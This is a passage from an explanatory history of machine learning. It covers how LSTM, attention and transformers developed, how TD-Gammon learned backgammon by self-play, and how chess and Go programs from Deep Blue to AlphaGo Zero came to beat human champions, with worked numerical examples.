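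LSTM took longer to prove useful in speech recognition. *Phoneme recognition in TIMIT with BLSTM-CTC* (2008) reports that LSTM misidentified 24.6% of the basic speech sounds in TIMIT, a standard set of recordings, about the same as the best rival systems. In 2013, Graves, Mohamed and Hinton wrote that LSTM had so far made little impact on speech recognition. They stacked several layers of cells and cut the error to 17.7%, a record. A network of ordinary recurrent units with nearly as many weights had an error of 37.6%, compared with 18.6% for the comparable LSTM. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers ran each experiment only once and the ordinary network could not use one of their training techniques.

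Speech recognition also improved without LSTM, however. In *A Survey of Recent DNN Architectures on the TIMIT Phone Recognition Task* (2018), the best LSTM network had an error rate of 15.0%, but a network without recurrence reached 16.5%, which was still better than the 2013 record.

LSTM's most visible success was in translation. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used one LSTM network to compress an English sentence into 8,000 numbers and a second to write French from those numbers. A single pair of networks scored 30.6 on BLEU, a scale up to 100 for how closely the wording matches human translations, and averaging the predictions of five pairs raised the score to 34.8. A conventional system that translated phrase by phrase scored 33.3, and the best system that year scored 37.0.

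That score depended on word order. When the network read the English words in reverse, its score rose from 25.9 to 30.6. Reversal puts the first English words close to the first French ones, which gives training some short gaps to start from. LSTM could bridge long gaps, but it evidently still learned short ones more easily.

In 2016 Google moved its translation service to LSTM. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster et al., 2016) describes a network with eight LSTM layers to read the source sentence and eight to write the translation, with skip connections like those of ResNet. Without these connections, stacks of LSTM layers worked well up to four layers and very poorly beyond eight. On isolated, simple sentences, human judges found about 60% fewer errors in the new system's translations than in those of Google's phrase-based system. By 2017 Facebook was also using LSTM,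 for some 4.5 billion translations a day. In 2019 both OpenAI Five and AlphaStar used it.

### Attention and the transformer

Google's system included another idea from 2014, called attention. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that squeezing a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers was a bottleneck, so they kept a separate list for every source word. Before writing each new word, their network calculated how relevant every source word was and used those scores to take a weighted average of the lists. To translate "the man" as "l'homme", for example, the network can draw on both English words when it writes "l'", which helps because the French article depends on the noun.

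With attention, the network's BLEU score rose from 17.8 to 26.8 and no longer fell on sentences of 50 words or more. The phrase-based system still scored higher, at 33.3, mostly because the network's vocabulary was limited to 30,000 words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, a version of the network trained for longer scored 36.2, compared with 35.6 for the phrase-based system.

Attention gives the network direct access to any earlier word, so the recurrent part had less information to store. The recurrent part was also slow to train. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, a recurrent network has to process each word in turn because each step uses the result of the previous one. A graphics processor that could handle thousands of words at once is therefore idle much of the time.

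Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed recurrence altogether and called the result the transformer. In it, every word produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The network compares each word's query with the keys of all the words, and uses the results to average their values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

A query and a key are each a list of d numbers. Multiplying them number by number and adding the products gives a score. Each score is divided by √d, and softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose d is 4 and one word's query gives scores of 4, 2 and 0 with three keys. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values that go with the keys were the single numbers 5, 2 and 1, the weighted sum would be about 3.9, which is closest to the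 value of the best match. The network can do this calculation for all words at the same time. The calculation ignores word order, so the network adds a code for each word's position to the input.

The smaller of two transformers trained for 12 hours on eight graphics processors. It scored 27.3 on English to German, against 24.6 for a single copy of Google's LSTM system, and used about a seventh of the computation. It did worse than Google's system on English to French, but the larger transformer scored highest on both, with 28.4 and 41.8. Faster training probably mattered more in the long run than the moderate gains in translation quality, because it made much larger networks and datasets practical.

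The drawback is that every word has to be compared with every other. According to Vaswani and colleagues' formulas, a self-attention layer with 512 numbers per word needs about a seventeenth of a recurrent layer's operations for a 30-word sentence, but about ten times as many as a recurrent layer for a 5,000-word text.

The last two milestones of the period, BERT and GPT-2, are both transformers. Google's BERT, of October 2018, learned from books and Wikipedia by filling in hidden words from the context on both sides. After a little extra training for each task, it set records on eleven language benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-2, of February 2019, had 1.5 billion weights and learned only to predict the next word, using text from eight million web pages. Without training on any of them, it set records on seven of eight benchmarks for predicting text, and it wrote coherent paragraphs. A system called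 ELMo had already learned from unlabelled text with LSTM earlier in 2018, so the method did not depend on transformers, but they made it easier to scale up.

### Recurrence returns

Interest in recurrent designs has since revived because attention takes a lot of computation on long texts, while a recurrent design's memory stays the same size however long the text is. *xLSTM* (2024), from a team led by Hochreiter, revises the original cell. According to *Benchmarking Transformer and xLSTM for Time-Series Forecasting of Heat Consumption* (2026), the old design could not revise what it had stored, could store little and did not run in parallel. The new gates use an exponential function, so they can exceed 1 and let an important late input outweigh what the cell already holds. One type of cell also stores a grid of numbers instead of a single number, and can process all the words of a training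 text in parallel.

The team compared language models by perplexity, which measures uncertainty about the next word, so lower scores are better. On text from the website of the music magazine *NME*, the version with only grid-like cells scored 13.1. Llama, a transformer, scored 14.1, and Mamba, another recent alternative to attention, scored 13.3. On pages from a Massachusetts state library, the grid-like version scored 5.9, Llama 6.5 and Mamba 6.1. A version that kept some cells that each hold a single number did slightly worse than Mamba on both sources. These are two of many text sources, and the models were small even for 2024.

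Other researchers have adapted the design to forecasting, in *xLSTMTime* (2024), and to recognising emotions in conversation, in *GatedxLSTM* (2025). Larger language models tend to combine recurrence with attention. In 2025 the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot AI released models in which three of every four layers are recurrent, with gates that control forgetting, and the fourth uses ordinary attention.

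### Which year belongs in the timeline?

Timelines usually enter LSTM under 1997. Leaving aside disputes over credit, several other years would also be defensible.

| Year | Step | Weights in the largest network |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Hochreiter analyses the vanishing gradient | – |
| 1996 | Conference paper on LSTM | – |
| 1997 | Journal paper, artificial tasks | 10,504 |
| 2000 | Forget gate | – |
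| 2009 | Handwriting contests | 583,289 |
| 2013 | Speech record | 6.8 million |
| 2014 | Translation | 384 million |
| 2016 | Google's translation service | – |

The conference paper is *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, also by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. The last column suggests that limited hardware was one reason for the delay. The translation network of 2014 was about 37,000 times the size of the largest network in the 1997 paper and took ten days to train on eight graphics processors. But hardware can't be the whole explanation, because the later successes also relied on the forget gate, training without step-by-step labels, and stacked layers.

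Deep Blue's victory also came in 1997, and newspapers around the world reported it at once. It took 12 years for LSTM to win a contest and 19 for Google's translation service to use it. A timeline compiled in 2000 would almost certainly have included Deep Blue and omitted LSTM, which appears beside it now only because later authors added it. For the same reason, any timeline is likely to be missing methods from the years just before it was written. The number missing is hard to estimate because the delay varies so much. The transformer appeared in June 2017, when fast processors and huge collections of text were already available, and BERT followed 16 months later.

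## How did TD-Gammon teach itself backgammon, and why did its success not spread at once?

Unlike LSTM, TD-Gammon won recognition almost at once, at least from backgammon experts. Gerald Tesauro built it at IBM in the early 1990s, using a small neural network that improved by playing against itself. By 1995 it was nearly as strong as the best human players, but researchers who tried the same method on chess, Go and Othello had much less success.

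In backgammon, two players race 15 checkers each in opposite directions along a track of 24 points, rolling two dice to determine how far they can move. A player can hit an opposing checker that stands alone on a point, sending it back to the start, and can line up checkers to block the opponent. The first player to take all 15 off the board wins. If the loser has not taken any off, the win is a "gammon" and counts double. Players can offer to double the stakes during a game, and an opponent who refuses loses the current stake.

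Looking ahead in backgammon takes a lot of computation because of the dice. There are 21 different rolls and about 20 ways to play each, so each turn has some 400 possibilities, more than ten times as many as a typical chess position. A backgammon program therefore depends mainly on its evaluation function. Tesauro's previous program, Neurogammon, had learned its function through supervised training on recorded expert games, helped by some hand-crafted features. It won the backgammon championship at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. But a program that copies experts also copies their errors, and Tesauro notes that experts had abandoned many of their firmest beliefs about backgammon over the previous 20 years.

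### Learning from the next prediction

Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, doesn't need an expert. Suppose a program gives White a 55% chance of winning and, one move later, a 70% chance. The second estimate takes account of what has happened since, so the first was probably too low, and the program can correct it without waiting for the end of the game. Richard Sutton published a general version of this method, called TD(λ), in 1988. After each move, it changes the network's weights by this rule:

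```
w[t+1] − w[t] = α · (Y[t+1] − Y[t]) · Σ λ^(t−k) · ∇Y[k]
                                     k=1 to t
```

- w[t] is the list of the network's weights at step t.
- α (alpha) is the learning rate, a small constant that sets the size of every change.
- Y[t] is the network's prediction for the position at step t. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of the next prediction.
- ∇Y[k] is the gradient at step k, here of the prediction instead of the error. Backpropagation computes it.
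- λ (lambda) is a number from 0 to 1 that controls how much a new surprise also corrects earlier predictions. The correction shrinks by a factor of λ for each step back.
- Σ adds up the terms for every step from the first to the current one.

In an example game, the three predictions of White's chances of winning are 0.50, 0.55 and 0.70, and White then wins. λ is 0.7 and α is 0.1, as in Tesauro (1992), *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*. To keep the arithmetic simple, each position has a single weight of its own, equal to its prediction, so each gradient is 1 for that weight and 0 for the others.

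| Change in prediction | Size | Correction to first | Correction to second | Correction to third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.05 | +0.0050 | – | – |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | 0.15 | +0.0105 | +0.0150 | – |
| 0.70 to 1 (White wins) | 0.30 | +0.0147 | +0.0210 | +0.0300 |
| **New prediction** | | **0.5302** | **0.5860** | **0.7300** |

The entry of 0.0105, for instance, is 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.7, with the factor of 0.7 included because the first position is one step further back than the second. If λ were 0, the first prediction would rise by only 0.005, because only the next prediction would affect it. If λ were 1, its three corrections would add up to 0.05, a tenth of the gap between 0.50 and the final result of 1. The intermediate predictions would cancel out, and the program would learn from the result alone.

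A table with one weight per position would be useless for the full game, which has more than 10²⁰ positions. In a network, all positions share the same weights, so correcting the prediction for one position also changes the predictions for similar ones. But no theory guaranteed that this would work. The proofs that TD(λ) settles on correct predictions covered only simpler, linear functions, and only cases where the program was not also choosing the moves. Tesauro warned that a program learning from its own games could get stuck with a poor strategy that looked good against itself.

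### The network and its games

The basic network had 198 inputs. For each of the 24 points, four inputs per player encoded whether that player had one, two, three or more checkers there, which makes 192. The other six recorded the checkers that were off the board or waiting to re-enter after a hit, and whose turn it was. The largest version had 40 hidden units. Four outputs estimated each player's chances of a normal win and of a gammon.

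The program combined these into an expected score by counting gammons double. If the four outputs were 0.45, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.10, White's expected score would be 0.45 + 2 × 0.15 − 0.30 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.25 points. For each roll of the dice, the program listed every legal move, evaluated the resulting positions and chose the best move for the player whose turn it was. It then applied the TD rule and did the same for the other player.

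The network started with random weights, so it played randomly. Early games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 between people, but they always ended because checkers move backwards only when hit. Within a few thousand games the network had learned to hit opposing checkers and to avoid leaving its own exposed. These lessons are linear, meaning that each checker on each point has a fixed value regardless of the others. After tens of thousands of games the network also learned how a checker's value depends on where the others are. For example, holding the seventh point helps to block the opponent early in the game but is a liability once the player's other checkers are home.

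The largest network trained on 200,000 games, which took two weeks on an IBM workstation. Tesauro gives a rough argument that it needed at least tens of thousands. Each game's result supplies one bit of information, or two counting gammons, while the network had several thousand weights that probably needed four to eight bits of precision each.

The network's predicted chances of winning were often wrong by about 10 percentage points, although good moves often differ from bad ones by one percentage point or less. It could still choose well because it made similar errors on similar positions. In one of Tesauro's examples, a player chooses between two moves whose true chances of winning are 84.6% and 84.0%. A network that estimates 84.2% and 84.3% picks the wrong move despite being very accurate. Estimates of 71.9% and 62.1% are far off, but they still lead to the right choice.

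### Two results under one name

Timelines often combine the results of two versions of TD-Gammon when they describe it as a program that came close to the best humans by self-play. The first version started with only the rules and the raw board. It won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool, a commercial-grade program from Sun Microsystems. Tesauro estimated that intermediate players win about 60% of their games against Gammontool and experts about 75%. The first version also won half of 10,000 games against Neurogammon. Tesauro called this level "strong intermediate".

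The most informative comparison was with an identical network trained on more than 15,000 positions in which Tesauro had marked the best move. That network won only 59.4% of its games against Gammontool, and it lost to the self-taught network by 45% to 55%. The tests against Gammontool slightly overstated the strength of both networks, because Gammontool finished the game for both sides once they had passed each other. The self-taught network was poor at this final race.

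The versions that approached the best humans still learned by self-play, but in addition to the raw board they received Neurogammon's hand-crafted features, such as the strength of a blockade and the probability of being hit. A network with these features had already reached 71% against Gammontool when the 1992 paper went to press. From version 2.0, the program also searched two plies, or half-moves, and considered the opponent's possible rolls and replies before choosing a move.

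Tesauro (1994), in *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*, reports the two results separately, but later summaries often don't. For example, the encyclopedia article *TD Gammon* says the network's 198 inputs encode expert-designed features, but the version with 198 inputs had no such features.

### How strong was it against people?

| Version | Opponents | Games | Net points | Points per game |
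|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Top players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 (by 1995) | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

TD-Gammon lost all three series, but by less each time. The series were too short to prove that it improved. The winner of each game scores at least one point, so over 40 games between equal players, luck alone typically produces a margin of six points or more.

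Experts' analysis of individual moves is better evidence. Robertie, a former world champion, judged version 2.1 to be within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans, and thought it would be the favourite in a long contest because it never got tired. Kit Woolsey, then ranked third in the world, studied dozens of its games and considered its positional judgement far better than his own, but he found weaknesses in technical positions that a person could calculate.

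The program also changed how people play. For 30 years, experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by moving a checker to a valuable but exposed point. TD-Gammon rated separating the two checkers furthest back as the better move. To compare the two openings, the program played thousands of games from each resulting position with different dice. This test was not fully independent because TD-Gammon played both sides, but a few top players then tried its opening and won tournaments with it. By 1995 the old opening had almost disappeared. In 2002, *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* reported that TD-Gammon with a shallow search surpassed even the best humans, and that at least two other neural-network programs appeared to as well.

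### The weaker program that beat a champion

TD-Gammon never won a match against a reigning world champion, but BKG 9.8, a weaker program, had done so in 1979. Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon University spent several years writing BKG 9.8, which used almost no search and learned nothing from its games. Its evaluation function summed hand-written features, such as the quality of a blockade, each multiplied by a coefficient that changed gradually with the state of the game.

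The gradual change was Berliner's main idea. If a program switches abruptly from middlegame to endgame rules, it will make bad moves to stay on whichever side of the boundary gives the higher score. In Berliner (1980), *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, the version with smooth coefficients scored about 61% against its predecessor, which lacked them. It also had 15 to 20% more backgammon knowledge, but Berliner thought this could not explain the difference.

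On 15 July 1979, in Monte Carlo, BKG beat the new world champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1 in an exhibition match for $5,000. The match lasted only five games. BKG won four of them, and the rest of its points came from doubled stakes.

Berliner himself judged Villa "certainly the better player". Villa made no serious errors with the checkers, though he did make a big mistake in refusing a double that, according to experts, he should have accepted. BKG made two serious checker errors, which could have hurt it badly without a lucky finish to the third game. When Berliner later gave BKG the 80 positions in which Villa had had a real choice, it chose the same move 51 times. Of its other 29 choices, Berliner judged one clearly better than Villa's and seven clearly worse, and did not feel qualified to judge the rest.

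Berliner estimated that a good intermediate player had about a one in three chance of winning such a short match against a world-class opponent. Local bookmakers had offered 3 to 2 against the machine, which implies a chance of at most 40%. Berliner told the *Pittsburgh Press* that the dice had favoured the program (Bishop, 1979, *Computer Beats Backgammon Champ*).

Robertie later estimated that BKG would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points per game against world-class players, compared with 0.2 to 0.25 for TD-Gammon 1.0 and almost nothing for version 2.1. BKG was therefore probably the weaker program, although its victory was more famous. A timeline of victories over champions only would include BKG but not TD-Gammon, even though self-play mattered much more to later AI than hand-written evaluation functions for backgammon.

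### Was it the method or the game?

In the late 1990s, Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair of Brandeis University questioned how much of the success was due to TD learning. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, trained a similar network of 3,980 weights by hill-climbing, one of the simplest methods available:

1. Start with a "champion" network whose weights are all zero.
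2. Make a challenger by adding small random numbers to the champion's weights.
3. Let the two play pairs of games, using the same dice with the sides swapped.
4. If the challenger wins at least three games out of four, move the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's. Then repeat.

This method learns only from wins and losses. It doesn't use backpropagation, predict the result or identify which moves caused it. Yet after 100,000 rounds, during which the required margin rose to seven games out of eight, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately strong program that Tesauro had made available. The best network the pair produced won 45%.

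The method was somewhat fragile. Ten repeats of the first run with the same schedule produced only one competitive network. All ten were competitive once the schedule depended on how often challengers were winning.

Pollack and Blair concluded that backgammon itself explained much of TD-Gammon's success. Draws are impossible, the dice constantly create new situations, and, most importantly, the lead can change hands until late in the game. When their network played itself, each side's chance of winning usually stayed between 15% and 85% while the checkers could still hit or block each other, so almost every move affected the result and the network could learn from it. In Monopoly, by contrast, an early lead tends to grow, so many later decisions hardly matter.

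They also found that networks learned faster through self-play than against any of three fixed opponents, because an opponent of equal strength keeps the chance of winning near 50%.

In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, an earlier version of the argument, Pollack and Blair had called TD learning "non-essential". In the 1998 paper they allowed that it provided "some advantage", but still claimed that their own program was about as skilled as Tesauro's 1992 networks. They could not compare them directly, because Tesauro had never tested those networks against Pubeval.

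In Tesauro (1998), *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”*, he supplied one:

| Network | Hidden units | Wins against Pubeval |
|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing | 20 | 40–45% |
| TD learning | 10 | 50.7% |
| TD learning | 20 | 55.7% |
| TD learning | 40 | 60.2% |

The fairest comparison is between the two networks with 20 hidden units. Tesauro estimated that they were 400 to 550 points apart on the rating scale used in human tournaments, about the gap between an average player and a world-class one.

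Tesauro suspected that hill-climbing had learned only the linear part of the game. Pubeval's evaluation functions are linear, so a network that had learned how values depend on context should have beaten it. When Tesauro repeated the experiment, his best network won 41% of its games and its weights stayed very small. The S-shaped function in each unit is almost a straight line near its centre, so a network with such small weights can compute little more than a linear function. He presented this as a hypothesis and left open whether hill-climbing would have learned more with more time or a smaller network.

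Tesauro's figures refute the claim of equal skill, but backgammon may still suit self-play unusually well. Tesauro had already observed that a linear evaluation function plays backgammon better than a typical human beginner. If his hypothesis is right, it also explains how a crude method could reach 40%.

In 2005 *GP-Gammon* reported that programs evolved by playing against each other, without TD learning, won 62.4% of 1,000 games against Pubeval. Tesauro's best 1992 network had won a slightly smaller share, though the difference could be due to chance. TD learning was therefore not the only way to reach that level. Pollack and Blair evolved the weights of a network instead of programs, so the result does not show how far their method could go.

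### Why other games were harder

Other researchers reproduced TD-Gammon's success in backgammon quickly, starting with Boyan (1992), in *Modular Neural Networks for Learning Context-Dependent Game Strategies*. In other games, as Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (2000), in *Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences*, remark, several attempts had produced only "lingering disappointment". They and Tesauro suggest several reasons:

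- **Exploration.** Dice force a program to face varied positions. Without them, it may play nearly the same game repeatedly and never discover its weaknesses.
- **Smoothness.** In backgammon, a small change in the position usually changes the chance of winning only slightly. In chess, moving one pawn by one square can turn a win into a loss, and a small network has trouble learning such jumps.
- **A useful first step.** Simple values for checkers on points already give decent play in backgammon. In chess and Go, the value of a piece depends much more on the pieces around it.
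- **Search.** People find it hard to look far ahead in backgammon, so a program with good judgement can compete without doing so. Chess requires deep search, and in the 1990s a neural network was too slow to evaluate all the positions involved.

Baxter and colleagues tested the first of these reasons with their chess program, KnightCap. They adapted TD learning to work with deep search and replaced the neural network with a faster linear function. KnightCap started with only the values of the pieces. Over three days and 308 games against people and programs on an internet server, its rating rose from 1650 to 2150, about the level of a human master. A copy trained on 600 games against itself scored only 11% against the version trained online.

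Self-play may need the variety that dice provide, but 600 games is very few compared with TD-Gammon's 200,000, so the problem could also have been too little practice. Starting values mattered too, since KnightCap gained only 300 points in more than 1,000 online games when every value in its evaluation function started out equal to a pawn.

Applying TD learning to many games with and without dice would test the role of dice, but Matthews (2006), in *Using Temporal Difference Learning to Train Players of Nondeterministic Board Games*, found that few people had tried it on dice games other than backgammon. Later programs mastered chess and Go by self-play, so dice cannot be essential. But those programs also used much larger networks, extensive search and far more computing power, so their success does not show which of the four obstacles mattered most in the 1990s.

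## How did programs come to beat champions at chess and Go?

TD-Gammon judged positions well but hardly looked ahead. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined a hand-written evaluation function with a search of more than 100 million positions a second. That combination never worked in Go. Programs did not beat the best Go players until 2016, using neural networks and a different kind of search.

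### Alpha-beta pruning

The minimax rule from the introduction assumes that each player picks the best available move. Alpha-beta pruning chooses the same move but skips many positions. In this example, White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the program checks them from left to right. The scores are from White's point of view.

| White's move | Scores after Black's replies | Value to White |
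|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 4 | 3 |
| B | 1, skipped, skipped | at most 1 |
| C | 6, 4, 2 | 2 |

Black would answer A with the reply that leaves White a score of 3. The first reply to B leaves White only 1, so B is worse than A whatever the other two replies are worth, and the program skips them. It evaluates all three replies to C because only the last one rules C out. White therefore plays A after seven evaluations instead of nine. Alpha is the score White has already secured elsewhere in the tree, here 3, and beta is the score Black can already hold White to.

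If the program had checked the last reply to C first, it would have needed only five evaluations. With the best possible ordering, a program needs to evaluate only about twice the square root of the total number of positions. For three moves by each side in chess, that means about 86,000 positions instead of 1.8 billion. The best order isn't known in advance, so programs approximate it by trying captures and previously successful moves first.

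### Deep Blue against Kasparov

Deep Blue's speed came from chips built only for chess. Ordinary processors searched the upper part of the tree, and the chips searched the last few levels and evaluated the positions there. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) puts the speed of one chip at 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. The 1997 machine had 480 chips, which could in principle search about a billion positions per second. IBM's *Deep Blue*, the designers' own account, gives an average of 126 million during the match, because it was hard to keep all the chips busy at once. In three minutes the machine typically looked about 12 half-moves ahead, and much further along forced sequences.

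Deep Blue's evaluation function added up about 8,000 features, from the values of the pieces to the safety of the king. The designers set most of the features' values by hand, with advice from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Grandmasters also prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions with recommended moves, and a database of 700,000 games guided the machine in other openings. The machine did no learning apart from some automatic tuning.

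After Deep Blue lost to Garry Kasparov 4–2 in 1996, IBM roughly doubled the machine's speed and extended its evaluation function. According to *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, a magazine article about the match, IBM also made the function adjustable between games. In May 1997 the new machine beat Kasparov 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws.

Six games are weak evidence of which side was stronger. If two equal players draw half their games and each win half of the rest, either one has a 39% chance of scoring at least 3½ points. A player expected to average 40% per game would still do so about one time in six. That player would be rated 70 points lower on the Elo scale, which predicts scores from differences in rating.

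The match showed that Deep Blue could compete with the best human player, but not that it was better. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that analysts later found he could have drawn, and he lost the sixth in only 19 moves after making a mistake in the opening. IBM then retired the machine, so there was no rematch.

Hsu had suggested that a faster chip might let a desktop computer beat the world champion. In 2006, the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2 on a personal computer without any special chips.

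### Why Go was different

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A group with no liberties left comes off the board. The player who controls more territory at the end wins.

According to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly et al., 2012), Go has about 200 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 300 turns, compared with 37 moves and 57 turns in chess. But size was not the main obstacle. Beginners often play on a 9 by 9 board, which has fewer legal positions than chess and about as many moves per turn, yet Coulom notes in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that chess methods failed there too.

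Go was harder for programs than chess mainly because its positions are harder to evaluate. Counting pieces gives a chess program a useful first estimate, but all stones in Go are alike, and one that looks useless may decide a fight a hundred moves later. Chess programs also wait until no captures are pending before they evaluate a position, but Go positions rarely become that settled. Three decades of work had produced more than 50 Go programs, but *The Way to Go* still put the strongest at an intermediate amateur level.

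### Judging positions by random games

Rémi Coulom's 2006 program, Crazy Stone, judged a position by finishing the game many times with largely random moves and averaging the results, instead of using a conventional evaluation function. If Black wins 60 of 100 such games, the position is probably good for Black, because many different continuations lead to a Black win.

Other programs had used random games before. Coulom's main contribution was to let their results decide which part of the tree to search next. The method, Monte Carlo tree search, repeats four steps:

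1. Start at the current position and move down the stored tree, favouring moves with good results so far but sometimes trying others.
2. On leaving the stored tree, play quick, partly random moves to the end of the game. Programmers call this a rollout.
3. Record the result at every position along the path.
4. Add the first new position to the tree.

Early results are noisy, so a program that always chose the move with the best average could abandon a good move after a few unlucky games. A formula published the same year by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári adds a bonus for moves the program has rarely tried. The formula guarantees that the search will find the best move given enough simulations, but the number needed can be far more than any computer can run.

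Crazy Stone won a tournament on the small board against eight other programs. Coulom attributed much of this to luck because the tournament had only six rounds. In longer tests, Crazy Stone won 61% of 100 games against Indigo, an older program that also used random games, but only 36% against the conventional program GNU Go, even with 16 minutes per game. Coulom doubted that such a search of the whole board would be reasonable at full size.

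Other programmers did so within a few years. Gelly and colleagues report that the best conventional programs ranked 6 kyu on a popular Go server, while by 2012 the best tree-search program ranked 4 dan, in the top 5% of players. Amateur ranks count down through the kyu grades and then up through the dan grades. Each rank is worth about one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player starts with, so the gain was about nine stones. Professionals were still well ahead. In 2010 the program Zen needed a six-stone start to beat the professional Aoba Kaori, and in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (2013), Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud still judged programs far weaker than the best human players.

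### AlphaGo's two kinds of network

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search but guided it with convolutional networks, which treat the board as a 19-by-19 image. A policy network suggests moves, and a value network estimates who will win. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team trained them.

The policy network first learned to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs. It was right 57% of the time on games it had not seen, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. A copy then improved by playing against its own earlier versions, and beat the original in over 80% of games.

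The value network was harder to train. All the positions in a game share one result, and neighbouring positions differ by only one stone, so a network trained on complete human games memorised the results. Its error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. The team therefore had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

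During a game, the search evaluated each new position with both the value network and a fast rollout, and averaged the two results. The complete program on one machine had an Elo rating of 2890. Its rating fell to 2416 without the value network, 2177 without rollouts and 2077 without the policy network.

The search worked better with the policy network that imitated people than with the self-trained copy, even though the copy was the stronger player. The team attributed this to people trying a variety of promising moves, whereas the copy had learned to concentrate on a single best one.

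### How AlphaGo chose what to search

At each position in the tree, AlphaGo followed the move with the highest total of Q + u, where

```
u = c · P · √(total visits to the position) / (1 + N)
```

- Q is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.
- P is the probability that the policy network gives the move.
- N is the number of times the search has already tried the move.
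- c is a constant that controls how much the program explores. AlphaGo used 5.

Suppose a position has only two legal moves and the search has visited it 100 times, so the square root is 10.

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Average result, Q | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Policy probability, P | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Visits, N | 90 | 10 |
| Bonus, u | 5 × 0.80 × 10 / 91 = 0.44 | 5 × 0.20 × 10 / 11 = 0.91 |
| **Total** | **0.94** | **1.01** |

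The search tries B next, although A has a much higher average so far and the policy network gives it a higher probability. If B's average stays at 0.10 after this visit, its total falls to 0.938 while A's rises slightly to 0.942, so the search returns to A. B would get many more visits only if its results improved. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, because a high average from a few visits may be luck.

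AlphaGo differed from Deep Blue mainly in how selectively it searched. AlphaGo's team estimated that the program evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in its first match against a professional than Deep Blue did against Kasparov.

### Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full-size board without a handicap. Fan won two of the five informal games they also played with much less thinking time, but he and DeepMind had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count. Fan was a second-dan professional, well below the world's best, so the match did not show that AlphaGo could beat a top player.

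Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, was a much stronger opponent than Fan. In March 2016, in Seoul, AlphaGo beat him 4–1. This version had larger networks than the one Fan had faced, and its value network was trained on games played with search. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 surprised professional commentators, who at first suspected a mistake and later admired it. Lee won the fourth game with an unexpected move 78, after which AlphaGo played several poor moves.

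A five-game match is little better than a six-game match as evidence of which player is stronger. If two players are equal, each has about a 19% chance of winning at least four games out of five. The best evidence that the program was stronger than top professionals came in January 2017, when a later version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against them. These were fast games, which favour computers, but luck can't explain 60 wins in a row. In May 2017, Master also won all three games of a match against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world.

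### Learning without human games

AlphaGo Zero, published later in 2017, used no human games, hand-made features or rollouts. One residual network with two outputs replaced the separate policy and value networks. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned from its own search. The program plays a game against itself, searching before every move, and training then adjusts the network to reduce this error:

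```
error = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²
```

The first term compares the actual result z with the network's prediction v. The second compares the share of visits each move received in the search, π, with the network's own probabilities, p. The third keeps the weights θ small, and its c is a different constant from the one above. In the example of moves A and B, the search divided its visits 90 to 10, while the network's probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2, so training would push the probabilities towards 0.9 and 0.1. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so the network improves by learning to match it, and the improved network makes the next search stronger.

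After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger network trained for 40 days beat Master 89–11. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human sequences and came to prefer some new ones, but it learned surprisingly late about ladders, long zigzag captures that people learn as beginners.

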